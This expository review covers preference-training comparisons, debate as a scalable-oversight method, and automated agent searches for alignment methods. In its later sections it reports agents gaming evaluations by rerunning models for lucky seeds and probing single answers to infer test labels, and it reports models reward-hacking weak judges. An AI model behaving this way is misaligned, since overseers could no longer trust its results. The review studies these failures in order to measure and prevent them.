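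The March study found that the choice of algorithm mattered much less outside the training task. At 1.5B, the best and worst algorithms differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 on MATH and 0.47 on the average of the general tests. No algorithm moved the model more than 0.3 points from its original average on the general tests, so the differences between algorithms there were bound to be small. This result therefore provides little evidence about training that is meant to change general behaviour.

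In other training, algorithms have differed widely outside the main task. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), DPO and SimPO scored almost the same on GSM8K with Mistral-7B (37.6% and 37.7%), but DPO averaged 24.3% over six tests, including GSM8K, while SimPO averaged 36.4%. Testing only GSM8K on that model would have missed most of the damage from DPO. Changing DPO's loss made up the whole difference. On a second model, the two algorithms' averages were less than a point apart.

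Whether the loss matters can also depend on the model. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports five runs per algorithm on two 8B models. On one model, SimPO ranked preferred answers correctly 51.2% of the time, against 47% to 48% for DPO and other algorithms that use a reference model. On the other, all the algorithms scored between 49.0% and 49.6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so neither result is a strong reason to choose SimPO.

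### Size and type of training

Model size made a 50-point difference, but this figure is not directly comparable with the others. A larger model costs more to run and is not an alternative to a training method. The figure also depends on the range of sizes tested, and would have been much smaller in a comparison of 6B with 7B models. Guidance on choosing a method depends on whether size changes the ranking of the methods.

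Rankings sometimes change with model size, and not only in post-training. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that 36 passes over a set of Wikipedia-based text worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but worse for one with 80 million. In contrast, *Sequent-Prover* (2026) found DPO ahead of supervised fine-tuning at all three sizes tested (4B, 9B and 27B) for agents that solve formal logic problems. At 4B, the DPO model solved 25 problems that the other did not, and the other solved 8 that the DPO model did not. At 27B the figures were 7 and 0. The lead at 9B, 13 problems to 8, could easily be chance. Together with the March results, this makes it plausible that DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning begins around 4B, but the tasks differ too much to fix a threshold.

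The claim that online training matters more than the choice of loss has better support. The March study could test it only at 0.5B and 1.5B, but *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by running the same DPO loss both offline and online. On a test of 500 maths problems, offline DPO scored 53.7%, online DPO 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%. On a chat benchmark, the scores were 53.2%, 83.1% and 75.2%. Moving DPO online gained 5 points in maths and about 30 in chat, while the choice between online DPO and GRPO changed the scores by less than 1 point in maths and about 8 in chat.

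Training does not have to be fully online to get this benefit. DPO still scored 58.9% on the maths test when the model that wrote the answers was updated only once every 100 training steps. The benefit seems to come from training on the model's own fairly recent answers, which fits the earlier finding by Xu, Fu and colleagues that DPO performs worse when its data differ from what the model would write.

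The stages of training can also interact. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes programming experiments in which a 3B Qwen model received between one and about three passes of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. The extra passes hardly changed its first-try success rate, which was 15.1% after one pass and 15.9% after three. But after GRPO, the share of problems it solved at least once in ten tries peaked at 80.6% with one pass and 67.1% with three. The extra fine-tuning had made the model's answers less varied, so GRPO had a narrower range of answers to work with. A 6.7B DeepSeek model resisted this effect, so the best amount of supervised fine-tuning depends on both the model and the training that follows.

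Many of these reversals are associated with features that a developer can measure, so the best-supported advice is conditional. If a model already solves some of its training problems and its answers can be scored reliably, training on its own recent answers is likely to do better than training on a fixed set. No well-tuned pairwise loss consistently beats the others in these comparisons, and DPO is a reasonable default as long as the developer also checks for damage outside the training task. This evidence covers mathematics, programming, logic and chat on models of up to 34B, and offers little guidance on safety training or much larger models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six preference algorithms in three model families at 3B to 4B, and likewise warns that its findings may not hold for production models of 70B or more.

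## Debate compared with one-sided advice to a judge

Comparisons of oversight methods can be as sensitive to their settings as comparisons of training algorithms, because the result may depend on who the judge is and what the judge can see. The most studied of these methods is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed it in 2018 and argued that it should work as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one system.

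### How the two methods work

Suppose a judge has to say why a starship captain in a short story turns her ship around. The right answer is that she distrusts her orders, the wrong one is that the ship is low on fuel, and the judge has not read the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates on questions of this kind in five steps:

1. Two debaters read the whole story. One has to defend "she distrusts her orders" and the other "the ship is low on fuel".
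2. The judge reads the question and says how probable each answer seems, perhaps 50% each.
3. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. They can quote short passages, which the software marks as genuine. The second debater might quote a line about a warning light on the fuel gauge.
4. The judge revises the probabilities and may ask questions, and the debaters reply in turn. The first debater could now quote a later line in which the crew refuel.
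5. The judge ends the debate at any point and gives final probabilities.

In consultancy, a single expert has to defend an answer chosen by coin toss. The judge questions the expert and then picks an answer. If the expert has to defend the fuel answer, the judge will probably hear about the refuelling only by asking the right question.

Judges tried to maximise the score

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Saying "50% each" at the start scores −1. With human experts, judges averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so the average judge would have scored better by declaring ignorance immediately than by questioning a consultant.

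### Gains that depended on a hidden text

The experts in those sessions were people, mostly university debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and consultants defending a wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared (78% for debate and 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 rarely quoted useful evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers were unconvincing. Judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%).

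Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, obtained better model debaters by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. The questions came from the same collection, and the judges again could not see the story:

| Judge | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
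| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

With model judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. This was encouraging for the oversight of stronger systems. But the debaters' and consultants' only advantage over the judges was access to the text, and judges became less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote from it. Debate may therefore have helped largely by showing judges the relevant passages. Khan and colleagues limited their conclusions accordingly to settings where debaters can offer evidence that the judge can verify.

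Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this limit on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Debate again beat letting the judge answer alone on these tasks, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked better still. In the other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. On the text-only tasks among these six, a GPT-3.5 judge did slightly better with debate and a Gemini Pro 1.0 judge showed no clear difference. The weakest judge did better alone, as did the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters.

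Debate's effect therefore depends on whether the judge can see the evidence. The comparison with consultancy was more consistent, since debate won on all the tasks. But a developer whose alternative is to let the judge answer unaided learns little from that result, because a method's advantage depends on what it is compared with.

### A baseline set by a coin toss

Consultancy was also at a disadvantage because half of all consultants had to defend a wrong answer, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it this way to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. In ordinary use, a model gives the answer it considers best. A user typically reviews one such answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

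The effect of the coin toss is easy to calculate. If the consultant defends the correct answer in a share c of cases, then

judge's accuracy = c × r + (1 − c) × s

where r is the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer and s is the accuracy when it defends the wrong one. For the human consultants, s was about 60%. With c at 50% and an overall accuracy of 74%, r must have been about 88%. Had the consultants been right 90% of the time, the same r and s would give 85%, slightly more than the 84% for debate. In practice s would probably fall, since experts tend to make their own mistakes on harder questions.

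Kenton and colleagues examined this by looking only at the sessions where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, an arrangement known as open consultancy. Judges then believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where one debater defends its own choice and an opponent attacks it, judges noticed wrong choices much more often but also rejected more right ones. If debate adds g points of accuracy when the model is wrong and costs l points when it is right, it helps overall only if

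(1 − c) × g > c × l

On the tasks with a hidden article, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, so debate could produce more accurate verdicts than open consultancy only if g was more than seven times l. It was not, and open consultancy was more accurate. A developer might still prefer debate, because rewarding a model for a wrong answer can do more harm than failing to reward a right one.

People also tend to defer to a model they expect to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 participants that a model was correct most of the time; it was correct on three of their four questions. The half who read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it moved less towards its answer than the others did, and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to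 chance. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%. In a second experiment, participants who checked a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

### Five pairings of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) removed both complications. The judges saw the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it assessed as wrong. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In debate, a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In consultancy, the proposer defended the same solution alone. In both cases, a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

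They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages two F1 scores of the kind R-Judge uses, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". This penalises judges who simply agree with the proposer. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has F1 scores of 82% for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", which average to a macro-F1 of only 41%.

The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy. Its last two columns show how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge had checked the solution for itself:

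| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in points (95% interval) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
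| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, debate helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two, where the critic was about as good as the judge. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage can't explain why debate helped in only the first three.

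The two parts of the condition either both held or both failed in each pairing, so the results cannot show whether one part would be enough without the other. The three successful pairings also contained the most capable models, so a broader difference in ability could explain their success. Elasky and colleagues describe the condition as a well-supported hypothesis about their five pairings, not an established law.

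They obtained more direct evidence for the first part by changing only the judge. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the same transcripts instead of the 35B model, debate's gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger judge did much better after consultancy but hardly any better after debate, as one would expect if it already knew most of what the critic offered. Judges can also be too weak to benefit, as with Qwen3-4B here and the weakest judge in 2024. A large gain from debate does not mean that oversight is reliable, since the scaling curves of Engels and colleagues (2025), which Elasky and colleagues cite, fall as the overseen system grows stronger.

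The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to be sceptical of the proposer's defence. Removing this and similar instructions improved the 35B judge's verdicts after consultancy by 8 points and halved debate's gain to 7.3 points. A comparison using only the original prompt would have overstated debate's benefit for a developer using the revised one.

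Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening position reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The 2024 experiments also showed no significant difference between one round and three. For labelling finished answers, a single independent critique can therefore replace a full debate and uses fewer resources. A second consultant was not an adequate substitute on the two Qwen pairings, because it added more advocacy without checking the first consultant's claims.

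### The gain to expect from a sixth pairing

A developer with different models wants to know what debate would do for them. The five gains average 9.0 points, but an average says little about a single new case. A 95% prediction interval is a range calculated by a method that, if its assumptions hold, captures the next result 95% of the time. For n earlier results,

prediction interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

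where s is the standard deviation of the results and t is a constant that allows for having estimated s from few of them. Here the mean is 8.98, s is 7.70, n is 5 and t is 2.776, so the interval runs from −14.4 to +32.4 points. The more familiar confidence interval for the average gain is much narrower, from −0.6 to +18.5, because it concerns the mean of all such pairings and not the next one.

The calculation assumes that the five pairings and the new one are independent random draws from the same population, and that gains follow a bell curve. Both assumptions are doubtful because the researchers chose the pairings, one Qwen model appears in two of them, and the gains form two clusters. The lower limit also comes more from the formula's symmetry than from evidence of harm, since the worst observed result was −0.2. The exact limits therefore mean little, but the five results are clearly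 too scattered for a developer who knows nothing else to predict whether debate will help.

Knowing a moderator can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the developer has found out whether the proposed condition holds for their models. Each prediction can then start from the average of the matching group and use the spread within the groups, which is only 1.03 points (with t now 3.182):

| What the developer knows | Expected gain | 95% prediction interval |
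|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the condition | +9.0 | −14.4 to +32.4 |
| The condition holds | +14.6 | +10.8 to +18.4 |
| The condition fails | +0.6 | −3.4 to +4.6 |

The last two intervals understate the uncertainty, so they are weaker support for definite advice than they appear. Elasky and colleagues identified the condition from the same five results. If the condition had no bearing on the gains, the three pairings it picked out would still have a one in ten chance of being the three with the largest gains. Some of the agreement within the first group must also be luck, because the gain for the Opus pairing alone is uncertain by about 10 points either way. When the judge's prompt changed, the first pairing's gain was 7.3 points, which is outside the interval for its group.

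Researchers could test the condition properly on new pairings by predicting before each debate whether debate will help. Meanwhile, a developer can check both parts of the condition on a few hundred solutions already known to be right or wrong, by comparing the critic's verdicts with the judge's and reading how the judge responds to criticism. This check is harder for tasks such as planning research, where few solutions are known to be right or wrong and oversight is most needed. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether the condition also holds for these tasks.

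### Experts who can change their minds

Debate's advantage also depends on which method it is compared with. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested a cooperative method in which two different models that disagree about a question look for the crux, the specific premise or step that divides them. In each turn, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the transcript and decides.

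The researchers compared this cooperative method with debate under 12 conditions, combining three sets of expert-level questions, two judges and two pairs of experts. The cooperative method won in 10 conditions, and in eight of those the margin was larger than chance would readily explain. Judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with it and 49.2% with debate. Exactly one of the two experts was right on each question, so choosing between their answers at random would have done about as well as debate. Judges averaged 57.0% even when they were simply shown each expert's separate case, without any interaction.

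That last result reverses the one from the Qwen pairings, where debate beat two separate consultants. The rules may explain the difference, since the critic in the May study could agree with the proposer, whereas Jiang and colleagues' debaters had to defend their first answer to the end. The tasks also differed, and a judge can test a program on an example more easily than it can check a claim in graduate-level chemistry.

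The cooperative method leaves the judge little to do. The experts agreed in all but 12 of 619 cases, and the judge then accepted their answer in all but two. The method's success therefore depends almost entirely on the experts, who sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. The better expert in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a developer who knew which expert was better could have got slightly more right answers by using that one alone. The method also assumes that the experts are honest, which oversight is supposed to establish. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better.

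### Human judges and training

Most of these judges were models standing in for people, and people may respond differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about little-known scientific developments, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started below 50%, so random guessing would have produced about half of its improvement, but it also finished ahead of the consultancy group. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the fall.

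*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy for people with strong prior opinions about COVID-19. Both those who shared the scientific consensus and those who doubted it judged factual claims more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Among those who shared the consensus, consultancy increased confidence in wrong answers about twice as much as debate did.

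All of these experiments tested debate as a way to judge answers, but its proponents mainly want to use it in training, where a model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker model judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they trained a critic alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. With the critic, accuracy also did not decline after its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

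This benefit depended on limiting criticisms to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, the critic learned that the judge favoured long criticisms and began to win almost every time. The researchers also found that a still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the first model answer the criticism made up for this. The advice to leave out rebuttals therefore applies to judging finished answers and may be wrong for training a model against a much weaker judge.

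## Two automated searches for alignment methods and whether their results transferred

In the comparisons described so far, people chose the methods and seldom tested more than about twenty at once. AI agents can now devise and test hundreds of methods in a few days. A larger search is more likely to find a good method, but also more likely to find one that scores well by luck or works only on the test used to score it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one such search in April 2026 and another in August. In both, researchers tried some of the most successful methods on other tasks and models.

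### Training a strong model with a weaker teacher

The April search concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model with labels or grades from a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed it as a way to study what happens when models outgrow the people who judge them. A small model stands in for the people:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for some task, then have it label new examples.
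2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best that the student could be expected to reach.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chat replies 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%. The PGR is then 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 0. Students can score higher because they have already learned much of the task in pre-training, so the labels only have to bring out that ability. Because PGR is a fraction of a gap, it gets noisier as the gap shrinks. An error of one point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 if the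 gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 if it is 5 points.

Burns and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the task and that no method worked in every setting. With plain training on the teacher's labels, their largest students often recovered more than half the gap on language tasks, but usually only about 10% when learning to predict which chat replies people prefer. They also tried adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. Training a chain of models of increasing size helped in chess, made little difference on language tasks and did not improve preference prediction.

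EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student. Students beat their teachers on all 21 datasets where there was room to do so, but no added method helped consistently. The confidence term did better than plain training on 16 of the 21, though the average gain was not statistically clear. This agrees with the original study, where the term had little effect at similar sizes. The replication gives little support to the general advice to add a confidence term, but both studies are consistent with adding one when the student is far larger than the teacher.

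### Nine agents and one dataset

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student one with 4 billion. The agents came up with ideas, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. In five days, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97, almost as good as training on correct labels.

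The agents had optimised their methods only on chat replies. The researchers then applied two of the ideas to checking mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, the best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human result. The other idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that this idea relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer on code.

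### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, meaning one trained at full scale for actual use. The model gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the idea the agents' "most effective method". The newsletter Import AI (2026) repeats this, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning method.

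The technical report contradicts them, identifying the idea as "EM posterior", which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, compared with 0.97 for the best idea and 0.93 for another. The technical report is the better source because it names the method and uses how it works to explain the failure. The failed trial is not evidence against the idea that carried over to both mathematics and code, because the researchers report no test of that idea on a production model.

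The EM posterior method tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. (EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a technique for estimating hidden quantities, which here are the correct labels.) It has four steps:

1. Ask the student, before any training, which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example.
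3. Combine the student's leaning with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule to get a probability that each reply is the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its new predictions to repeat the estimates. Do this twice.

Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and prefers reply B, while the student gives reply A a 90% chance of being better. The odds for A are then 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9 to 1, so the method favors A despite the teacher's label. If the student gives A only a 52% chance, the odds for A fall to 0.46 to 1, and the method assigns B a probability of 68%, close to the 70% implied by the teacher's label alone. A student with no strong preference therefore learns little more than the teacher's labels.

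Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that this is what went wrong with Sonnet 4, whose leanings on the production data were too weak to correct the labels usefully. They suspect the problem was how they asked the model, since they only had it answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first. If so, asking differently might make the method work.

The failures on code and on Sonnet 4 both suggest that how well such a method works depends on how well the student can judge the task before training. A developer could measure that ability before adopting the method. But like the proposed condition for debate, this explanation came after the results and still needs testing on new cases.

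### Ten failures and several benchmarks for each

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August search by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained a small open model for up to two days. They typically tried 150 to 200 methods, each with about 30 minutes of training. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions.

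Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of misbehaviour. The score on a benchmark was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

This resembles PGR, except that the upper limit is a perfect score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product), so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, whereas one that closes 50% of each gap gets 50% on both measures.

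The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, which the agents had not optimised for. Some of these benchmarks were quite different from the originals, such as the tool-based InjecAgent for prompt injection (planting malicious instructions). Others were closer, such as new games from the same collection for power seeking.

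The researchers then repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, sometimes from a different family, and the gains persisted. They also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, converses with the model under test and grades its behaviour. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

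Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods in the August search, although Anthropic's summary states that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. For five of the methods, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The official check did not catch this because it rejected a method only if the drop was statistically clear, which took roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell.

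### Optimising a single benchmark

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues ran a prompt-injection search with only one. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so it made the model slightly worse on one and hardly changed the other. The researchers conclude that the method had fitted surface features of the one benchmark. But a chart in their full report shows that it also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the held-out test in the main study. Someone who had tested the method only on InjecAgent would have thought it general, so a single benchmark can be too few for testing a method as well as for optimising it.

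A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three teams, each with eight agents, optimised different benchmarks, and all three succeeded. On the StrongREJECT team, for example, half the agents closed at least 79% of the gap. But when the researchers tested each team's winner on three measures the team had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

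Using more benchmarks helps because a trick that works on one often fails on another, but it doesn't protect against a trick that works on all of them. A model that refuses everything would pass every jailbreak test, so the researchers also checked whether models still answered harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed this check closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed.

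The same thing happened in a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters. The score combined measures of ten kinds of harm but did not penalise refusals. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best one they accepted scored 21.6.

### How much of a winning score is luck

The best score in a large search is usually too high, even if nobody cheats. Each measured score is the method's true quality plus some noise, and the method that comes first has probably had favourable noise. This is selection bias. If n methods are equally good and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, then on average

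best measured score − true quality = σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the average largest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve. The table shows the effect with a noise of 3 points:

| Equally good methods tried | m(n) | Average overestimate of the winner, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 7.9 |

The highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods looks about 8 points better than it is, so a researcher who saw only that method's score might report an improvement where there was none.

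Noise of 3 points is realistic for the August search. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each, so a score of 70% has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the untrained model scored 50%, that error is 6.5% of the gap between its score and 100%, and averaging over four benchmarks halves it to about 3%. Every method was tested on the same questions, so some of this error was common to all of them and could not affect which one scored highest.

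The bias is smaller if the methods really differ. If their true qualities also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of τ (tau), the average overestimate becomes

m(n) × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With σ at 3 points and τ at 10, the top score among 150 methods overstates that method's true performance by only 2.3 points, because the winner is now likely to be a truly better method. Luck therefore cannot explain most of the gains in the August search, where the winning method on deception closed 82% of the gap. But it could easily affect which of several good methods ranks first.

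It also makes comparisons with human researchers unfair. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had no chance to revise them after seeing results. They acknowledge that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. It matters even more whether the agents' methods are compared with the average human idea or the best one. Anthropic's chart for deception compares the agents' winning methods, which closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, with the average human idea, which closed 20%. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea, according to Anthropic.

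Agents can exploit noise deliberately. In April they could submit as often as they liked, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues admit that this made the test set part of the development process. Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest model. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. In August, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning an unchanged model in case it scored higher. In its reasoning, one agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

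Fresh tests remove the bias, provided that nobody uses them to choose the winner. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods for the later tests, so they treat Petri, which played no part in the choice, as the final test. For two failures they also used Petri to examine methods from different parts of the ranking. Its scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

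| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks distinguished poor methods from good ones, but the winner did barely better than a mid-ranked method. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that the small models may have reached their limit, or that further gains may be slow. Luck near the top of the ranking may also have contributed.

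The researchers also ran two searches in which the agents could use only unusual methods. For sycophancy, the winning unusual method closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, against 23% for the winning ordinary one, but did worse in the Petri audit. For power seeking, the two winners tied on the benchmarks at 41%, but the unusual one was far safer in the audit. A developer who trusted the benchmarks would have chosen the wrong method for sycophancy and had no reason to prefer either for power seeking. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but like the results in the table, they are a reason to give little weight to small leads among the top methods.

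### A search on a production checkpoint

The August study also included a model meant for actual use. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. It tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

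This result does not contradict the Sonnet 4 result, because the two experiments tested different things. In April the researchers took a method that had worked on a small model and tried it on a production model. In August the agent searched on the production model from the start, so no method had to transfer. The agent also optimised the same Petri score that the researchers reported, so the 65% is closer to a result on training data than to a held-out test. It was the best of more than 50 attempts, so it is probably partly due to luck. The released model's 72% was not selected this way, so the true difference may be larger than 7 points.

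Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That comparison covers only the ten failures in the audit, but a company also trains a model for many other purposes. Chen and colleagues note the same limit in their results. They add that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that nobody has tested whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their capability checks covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. They also warn that the findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. For new or very rare failures, there may be no benchmark for an agent to optimise.

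### Why the outcomes differed

The most attractive explanation is that the August agents had to do well on several benchmarks, while the April agents had only one dataset. The single-benchmark experiments support this because they changed the number of benchmarks and kept most other things the same. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since the best April idea came from chat data alone and still worked on mathematics and code.

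The difference between the tasks may matter as much. In the April search, a method had to recover correct answers from a teacher model that was often wrong, so its success depended on what the particular student model had already learned. In the August search, the desired behaviour was clear from the start, and the agents could write rules and examples for it. The agents also relied heavily on techniques that had already worked on several models and were therefore more likely to work on another. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals followed one published approach, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO.

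These figures also suggest that the best training method depends on the failure, although agents that read the same literature would tend to converge on the methods most popular there. Chen and colleagues tested the choice of training method more directly for sycophancy. When they limited the agents to supervised fine-tuning, the agents closed at most 6.0% of the gap, whatever data they used. Adding a term that trains a model to match its own better answers raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. This is a case study with one model and one run of each kind, but it is evidence against general advice that the training objective hardly matters.

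The August tests of transfer were also easier. The researchers compared trained models with untrained ones, which they chose because those had the most room to improve. The larger models in the main study had at most 14 billion parameters. Beating an untrained model shows that a method has some benefit, but a developer choosing between two methods needs to know which has more. The Sonnet 4 trial tested only one idea, with one way of questioning the model, so it is weak evidence about the other April methods.

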